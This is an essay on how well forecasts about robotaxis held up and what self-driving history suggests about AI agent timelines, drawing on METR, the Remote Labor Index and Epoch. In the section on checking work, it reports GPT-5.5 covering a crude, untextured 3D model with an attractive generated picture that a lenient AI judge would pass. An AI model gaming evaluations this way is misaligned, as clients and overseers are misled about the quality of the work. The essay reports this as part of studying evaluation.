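Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Beside the prediction, he noted that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* and the January 2025 scorecard that follows it, Brooks accepts that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he predicted. But he doesn't count it, and instead puts it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but in his view are not what companies had promised.

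Brooks's main reason, which is also his reason for rejecting the executives' promises, is that Waymo's cars get help from people. His mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists three groups of helpers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell cars what to do in confusing situations, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He argues that this help matters because driverless taxis were supposed to transform the economics of the business by removing the cost of a driver.

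Brooks describes one occasion, in November 2025, when he thinks a Waymo car needed help. A delivery truck was parked on the steep street outside his house with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. The empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he stood in front of it to protect the truck driver, whom he believed it had not detected. Eventually the car turned partway around, paused, and drove off up the hill. He inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to stop, sometimes half a block from his house in the rain, so passengers don't have quite the free choice he described.

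Critics think Brooks has changed his definition of self-driving. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of his post, one reader calls his standard so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Even if Waymo's cars needed help only once every 1,000 miles, the reader suggests, Brooks could still object that this would mean 3.26 billion interventions over the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The reader also doubts Brooks's claim that the cars get help every mile or two, having heard from friends that it was more like every 100 miles, but Waymo doesn't publish the figure.

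The critics have a good case based on the 2018 wording. It has no rule about remote staff, and "driverless" most naturally means that a taxi has no driver. Brooks also treats remote help as incompatible with Level 4, although SAE's definition allows it. Paying people to shut the taxis' doors adds to a company's costs, but those people don't drive the taxis.

But Brooks had already made this objection in January 2024, when he refused to count Cruise's service as driverless. That was five months before Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco, so he did not invent the objection to rescue this prediction. Refusing to count Cruise didn't protect his earlier prediction either, because Cruise had started charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022, after the date he had given. In 2018 he had also warned that people would claim his events had already happened, which shows that he expected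 arguments over definitions, but the warning doesn't give a way to settle them.

Brooks has a better defence in his original 2018 post. He wrote that his milestones are "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the real test is whether the owners of driverless taxis are making money. Waymo is probably still unprofitable, and if so, the 2032 prediction has not yet failed by that standard. If Waymo becomes profitable before 2032 while still using remote staff, his only defence will be the objection to remote staff that he added later.

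In the mid-2026 post he relaxes the rule for another prediction, allowing services with remote staff to count towards 50 cities. He still declares that prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to reach about five times as many cities in 2027 alone. The reasoning is sound, because if services with remote help can't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, services without it can't either. Relaxing the rule for the 2032 prediction, which he leaves open, would make that prediction wrong unless he relied on the profit test.

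Another reader on Hacker News suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put the predictions on an independent platform such as Metaculus. That would have required agreed wording in 2018 and someone other than Brooks to judge his predictions, although it would not have removed every dispute.

### Did he foresee a successor to deep learning?

One of Brooks's AI predictions raises a similar problem. In 2018 he expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027. The prediction could have failed if the idea emerged before or after those dates. He added that the new idea would be one that people were already working on and had published papers about.

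Brooks now says that large language models fulfilled his prediction. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and became the dominant subject in AI during 2023. It built on the transformer paper, which had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and is the approach Gary Marcus favours.

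But language models are deep learning, so the prediction, taken literally, has not come true. Brooks himself described their "layer upon layer" of simple units in his January 2025 scorecard, and he wrote in the 2026 one that they are built on the same sort of networks as deep learning, with many more layers.

A discussion under the original post supports a more generous reading. A commenter named Yann agreed with almost everything but wanted to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning", which means training on examples that people have labelled. He argued that deep learning was like the heat engine in general, not the steam engine, and would not go away. Brooks replied that he had not meant it would go away. He expected the hype to burst and a "new poster child" for AI to take over, which graduate school applicants would mention more often than deep learning.

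Brooks gave that explanation in 2018, so he can't have made it up to fit ChatGPT. By that standard, he correctly predicted that a new subject would capture people's attention, and when. But this was a prediction about fashion, and it doesn't show that he foresaw the limits of deep learning. Yann's amendment fits what happened more literally, because language models learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled.

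### Robotaxis in London on 22 June 2026

At a 2013 event in London, someone asked Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, when robotaxis would arrive there. He answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*, Templeton (2026) says he gave the exact day as a joke but based the date on his real expectations.

When he made the prediction, no city had a robotaxi service, and nobody could order a driverless ride even in the suburbs of Phoenix until seven years later. By early 2026, London was close to having a robotaxi service. *Waymo says it will expand to Europe next year with London launch* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Waymo planned to begin with safety drivers in the cars and to offer paid rides there in 2026. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) describes a February test run by the British company Wayve, whose car avoided jaywalkers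 and cyclists and navigated roadworks. The government's robotaxi trials were due to start that spring.

As 22 June approached, Templeton wrote that three companies were waiting for regulators to let them launch. He calls his prediction "impossibly spot on", which is right if "arrive" means that companies had brought the cars to London and wanted to start. Londoners could not yet order one. Five months later, in mid-November, Waymo was still carrying the public only in the United States.

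Even if London's first driverless service opens in 2027, Templeton will have missed by about a year on a forecast made 13 years ahead. Most executives did far worse on forecasts made three to five years ahead. But one good guess is weak evidence of skill, especially when people remember it because it came close. If 30 commentators had picked dates at random over a 15-year period, about two would have been within six months of the right date. Templeton's date deserves more credit than a random guess because he says he reasoned his way to it, but one would need to see his other forecasts to judge how good that reasoning was.

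### Level 5 by 2030

The programmer John Carmack, who co-created the video game *Doom*, has bet that Level 5 self-driving cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, took the other side. Atwood writes in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that the loser will give $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. He likes the idea of self-driving cars but thinks everyone underestimates how hard they are to build.

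The terms are unusually precise. The car must perform every driving task under all conditions, except in natural disasters and emergencies. After the passenger chooses a destination, the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

Waymo already carries the public in several of those ten cities, including Los Angeles, Houston and Phoenix, but its cars don't meet the bet's requirement of Level 5 autonomy. They drive only inside mapped areas, and since November 2026 they have not carried passengers on freeways. In January 2026 Brooks noted that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5. With three years left, Atwood is the clear favourite to win the bet.

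The bettors could still disagree about who won. Suppose that by 2029 a taxi can drive itself anywhere in Los Angeles in any local weather, but can't take a passenger to a snowy mountain town. It would meet an ordinary reader's idea of a fully self-driving car in a major city, yet SAE would class it as Level 4 because it works only within limits. The ban on human interaction raises the question Brooks asked about Waymo, since a car that gets advice from a remote worker could qualify if the ban covers only the passenger, but would fail if it covers anyone. The bettors could also dispute whether the exception for emergencies includes a power cut like the one that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

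### Verdicts that changed

Some observers announced who had been right while the outcome was still changing. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (December 2021), the economist John Quiggin called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature". Computing had advanced quickly for decades while transport had barely changed, and successful trials in the desert persuaded him that computing had now transformed transport too. But those trials had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He had also hoped it was true, because he had never liked driving and self-driving cars would help people over 75, an age he was approaching.

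When Quiggin wrote this, Waymo had been selling driverless rides near Phoenix for more than a year. One of his readers pointed out that the company was cautious and expensive but its system worked. Two and a half years later, anyone could order one of its rides in San Francisco. Quiggin's prediction was too early, but his retraction may have overstated how wrong he was.

In January 2024, three months after California suspended Cruise's permits, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik reviewed Brooks's scorecard in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*. He wrote that the arrival of robotaxis may at first have confounded sceptics, but that the sceptics were "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered the cars off the streets. That was true of Cruise, but Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout, and it opened its service there to everyone less than six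 months after the column appeared.

Hiltzik's description of Waymo as a "money pit" for Alphabet was better supported. He also said Brooks's predictions had held up very well, which was fair in January 2024, when the most doubtful of them had not yet become an issue.

A year later Brooks predicted that if Waymo could not expand fast enough by the start of 2027, with profit in sight, large-scale use of cars with remote help would be "dead for at least a decade or two". Waymo was operating in three cities at the time. It has since added about ten more and continued to raise money, so the idea doesn't look dead, though the company has yet to show that it can make a profit. Brooks didn't say how many cities would be enough or when Waymo had to be profitable, so people can disagree about whether it has succeeded.

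Some sceptics have changed their minds. The newsletter post *I was wrong about self-driving* is by a writer who had believed that the technology would always be "5 years and one milestone away" from wide use. The writer had expected it to work in places such as retirement communities and college campuses, but not on chaotic city streets, and thought the public would not tolerate a single collision and local politics would block any wide rollout. The writer reconsidered after seeing Waymo's test cars in New York, with people at the wheel.

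The writer concedes all three points, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Waymo's service in San Francisco and its injury record are strong evidence against the belief that the cars could not cope with a dense city. The public has also tolerated collisions, including fatal ones that involved Waymo cars. The writer may concede too much on politics. The post praises Waymo for moving slowly enough to have "earned the right to now go faster", but California's freeway ban of November 2026 shows that regulators can still slow it down.

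Judging by their retractions, neither Quiggin, who was enthusiastic about self-driving, nor the newsletter writer, who doubted it, had set a date and a measurable threshold. Each therefore had to decide when the evidence was strong enough to admit a mistake, and recent events influenced that decision. Christiano could not choose when to concede, because he had to pay once his deadline passed with too few cities.

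## Does the history of self-driving tell us how fast other AI will arrive?

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations years before the public could use them, so people often cite them as a guide to how quickly AI will take over other work. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, made this comparison in October 2025 when he predicted that AI agents would take about a decade to work properly. Agents are programs that do a job in many steps, such as writing and testing software, without a person directing each step. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which allows an early test of the comparison.

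### A perfect ride in 2014

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy recalls riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the Google project that later became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Driverless rides opened to the public six years later in the Phoenix suburbs and ten years later in San Francisco.

One good ride is weak evidence of reliability. A car that makes a mistake on one trip in ten still gives nine in ten visitors a perfect ride, and those visitors couldn't tell it from a car a thousand times as reliable. Karpathy told Patel that he is now "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations of anything.

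Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration the "march of nines". Each additional nine of reliability means a tenth as many failures, and in his experience each takes the same amount of work. If a product needs five nines (99.999%), a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only a fifth of the job, although it looks nearly finished. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

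He expects something similar for agents, by which he means something like an employee or an intern. In October 2025 he thought existing agents couldn't do such a job because they lacked intelligence, couldn't remember what people told them and were poor at using a computer. He also argued that serious software resembles driving, since one mistake can expose the personal records of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, while an agent that writes code constantly would produce seven years' worth of output much sooner. An agent with a human's error rate per line would therefore make far more mistakes per day than a person.

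Karpathy's estimate of a decade was a judgement based on 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. He said that when he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me". The history of self-driving doesn't give a more exact figure, because its length depends on where one starts and stops counting. A truck built at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986, 34 years before the Phoenix service opened to everyone. Karpathy doesn't accept that self-driving took a decade, because he will count it as finished only when people no longer need a driving licence.

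### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving to argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, even after the technology works. A better model does little to shorten the time developers need to gather evidence of safety in real conditions, or the time that the organisations using or regulating a system need to adapt to it.

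Radiology may be a better example of slow adoption than self-driving, because hospitals kept hiring radiologists for years after accurate programs were on sale. Slow adoption can't explain why robotaxis missed their first deadlines, since the cars weren't ready.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers that July, argued that the framework remains correct unless something breaks the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception for self-improving AI is a large one, since many people who expect rapid change expect it for that reason. The safety argument is also weaker for work in which mistakes do little harm, such as drafting an advertisement.

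### Work that can be checked and redone

Paul Christiano, who had just lost his bets on robotaxis, argued in 2023 that people were drawing too broad a lesson from them. He said driving is unusual even for humans, because most of it is easy and a good driver is one who avoids mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and reconsider their code before anyone uses it. He added that in many jobs the exceptional moments are opportunities to do something valuable, so missing one does less harm than a crash.

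A simple calculation shows how much checking can help. Suppose an agent does a job acceptably 60% of the time, and a checker passes all the good work and rejects a share d of the bad. The agent tries again after each rejection. The share of accepted work that is good is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d))

If an agent fails four times in ten and a checker catches half of the bad work, 75% of the accepted work is good. If the checker catches 99% of the bad work, 99.3% of the accepted work is good. A car can't use this method, because it can't take back a turn into oncoming traffic. The method also depends on a reliable checker, which for some kinds of work may be as hard to build as a reliable agent.

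Christiano's other main argument is that driving could be as hard to automate as being a scientist, or harder. People tend to assume that driving is easier than science or engineering because most adults can do it. But everyday skills are often harder for computers than the ones people consider intellectual, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution had a very long time to tune animals for perceiving the world and reacting quickly, and hardly any to tune them for mathematics. Christiano points out that this idea was familiar long before 2016, so it wasn't invented to excuse a failed forecast. His argument is supported by the fact that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected automated truck driving to come before publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

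Patel also suggested to Karpathy that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding that a person in the road is waving cars down. General models already have much of this, he said, so using them in a new line of work might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still had many gaps and nobody knew exactly which abilities they provided without further work. He agreed more readily that software spreads faster than cars, and said that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

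The battery in a car also limits the size of the model the car can run. In a discussion under Christiano's post, a reader estimated that Tesla's driving chip used 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving. That is about 0.7% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. Ten times as much computing on the same kind of chip would use nearly 7% of the battery, and a hundred times as much would use most of it. Developers of language models did not have this limit, and making the models larger was one of the main ways they improved them.

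Christiano concedes that self-driving holds one general lesson, which is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than one would guess from academic benchmark scores. He expects this to be true throughout machine learning, and says he underestimated the gap for cars because he was looking from outside. He also gives sceptics a little more weight than he used to, but only a little, because he had thought the event that didn't happen was only about as likely as not.

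His forecast for AI in general was almost the same as his revised one for cars. He gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. The people he asked about self-driving had thought 30% too high, but the AI researchers he respected most thought his 30% for 2033 too low. That is a reason to expect AI in general to arrive sooner relative to his forecast than robotaxis did, though his choice of researchers may have biased the comparison.

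### METR's comparison

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure whether AI has improved more slowly at driving than at other skills. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. To find the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer.

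METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended this to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's system needed a different method because a drive isn't a separate task with a right answer. METR used a website that collects Tesla owners' reports to get the average distance between disengagements, the occasions when the system stopped driving or the driver took over. It weighted city and highway miles equally and converted them to time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

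It then assumed that the chance of a disengagement is the same in every minute. If disengagements come every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to a half when

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

A system that drove for an hour between disengagements on average would have a horizon of about 42 minutes.

Tesla's horizon had been doubling every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year), while horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. A tenfold gain takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. The table shows how long one or more tenfold gains would take at these rates.

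| Tenfold gains | Doubling every 20 months (Tesla) | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 20 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 11 years | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 22 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |

For a car, a tenfold gain means a tenth as many failures, which is one of Karpathy's nines. He remembers two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. Tesla improved more slowly than that in METR's data. But his figure was a rough recollection, and the Tesla owners' reports may cover different years and different kinds of failure.

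The table also shows that a march of nines doesn't have to be slow. Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, but a field that works faster will get through its nines sooner. Doubling every six months for a decade would bring six tenfold gains, or a millionfold improvement. Someone who accepts METR's rates for software and still expects agents to take a decade must think either that agents need an enormous improvement or that the rates will fall.

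However, a 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept. On METR's own software tasks, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length halves. A model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed at 65% of 50-minute tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks about 200 times shorter than its horizon, or 30 seconds long. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the middle, where METR measured it best, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks may need to be for a model to do them dependably.

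METR warns that any single result is noisy. Owners may use Tesla's system mainly on roads where they expect it to work. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but it doesn't publish the data METR would need to include it. For several of the other benchmarks, nobody had timed people on the tasks, so METR estimated the times. One researcher relied partly on memories of how long programming puzzles took when preparing for job interviews.

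The comparison also mixes real use with tests. Tesla's figures come from public roads, while all the others come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work and easier to improve on through training. Benchmark designers may also choose skills that are about to improve. So some of the difference in speed could come from comparing tests with real use, rather than from a difference between driving and software.

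One result supports a cautious version of Christiano's argument. For tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. Looking and acting were much harder for the models, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, but progress was faster than in driving. METR found no skill, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

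### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as Karpathy's interview, is a better test of his forecast because it uses work that somebody paid for. It collects 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers as examples of their past work, including animations, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

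In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Evaluators marked down 46% of the agents' results for poor quality and 36% for being incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two makers, reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for the newer model.

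| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | Projects failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58.7% |

Successes rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while failures fell by only 40%. By Karpathy's measure, agents were still well short of their first nine, or 90% reliability. The gain still mattered, because a tool begins to be useful between 2% and 40%, and the march of nines describes only the progress after 90%.

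The odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure, are one way to treat both ends of the scale alike. They rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% about nine months after the November result and 99% about nine months after that. This is a crude extrapolation from a single year. The last projects may be much harder than the first, and clients' tastes differ enough that 99% may be out of reach even for another professional. But progress would have to slow severely for 90% to take until 2035.

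Some of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. The October 2025 agents ran in fairly basic set-ups. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it, which is the kind of checking Christiano had in mind. These gains matter as much as gains in the model for forecasting when agents will become useful.

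Cost still mattered. The July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate ($150 / 0.158), which is more than the average freelancer's fee. At a 41.3% success rate, it would have cost about $363. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

### Can anyone tell which work is good?

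The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that step too. It built an AI agent that opened each result in the proper software and judged whether a client would accept it, then adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators'. On newer models, the agent was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while people had accepted only 6.25%, so at most about 35% of the results it passed were good enough.

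In one case, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude and untextured, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge that looked only at the picture would have approved it.

This weakens Christiano's argument for part of the economy. A programmer can often run a test that settles whether code works, but no such test exists for an architect's drawings or an advertisement. In those fields a person still has to check the work, much as a radiologist checks a program's marks on a scan. Unlike in driving, the person can check afterwards, without time pressure, and a failure usually wastes only time.

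The same update gives a reason to be careful with METR's measure. On the freelance projects, the models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some jobs that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon can't describe abilities this uneven. The index itself leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could replace an employee.

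Researchers at Epoch AI came closer to that question by testing models on tasks their own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning a research project. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Partial marks can be misleading. If a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a job's ten requirements, it would meet all ten on about 1% of attempts. In practice failures cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but someone still has to finish a job that meets only two thirds of its requirements. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

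### What became of the decade?

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within weeks of the interview. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents were writing 80% of it by December. Willison (2026) quotes him saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In a later talk, quoted by Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy urged people who formed their opinion of AI in 2025 to look again. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on training models.

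These statements show that he badly misjudged the next few months of coding. They don't settle the decade estimate, because in October 2025 he was describing an agent that a company could hire in place of an employee, and Epoch's results suggest that no such agent existed in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed at the time that the estimate depended on what kind of AI was meant. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wrote that a decade seemed "like an eternity" for useful agents but less unreasonable for AI that could do everything a person can. He also rejected an assumption behind the estimate, that AI would progress from 2025 to 2035 at about the pace of the previous ten years, because investment had grown so much and AI was already speeding up its own development.

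Karpathy had offered his forecast of a decade as a correction to even shorter ones. He called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at an AI party in San Francisco, which implies that people there expected one or two years. For coding, their forecasts were more accurate than his. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern more widely over the 18 months to October 2026. When the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. Their forecasts were much more accurate than those of car executives, but also covered much shorter periods.

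Adoption is still the part of the self-driving story that best fits other AI. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Karpathy's rough guess that 20 million people were using the leading models for complex projects by October 2026, while about six billion had hardly used a language model. It also cites Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of that year. That is still a minority nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, but it is a far larger share than robotaxis had of Americans' driving, which was about one mile in 10,000.
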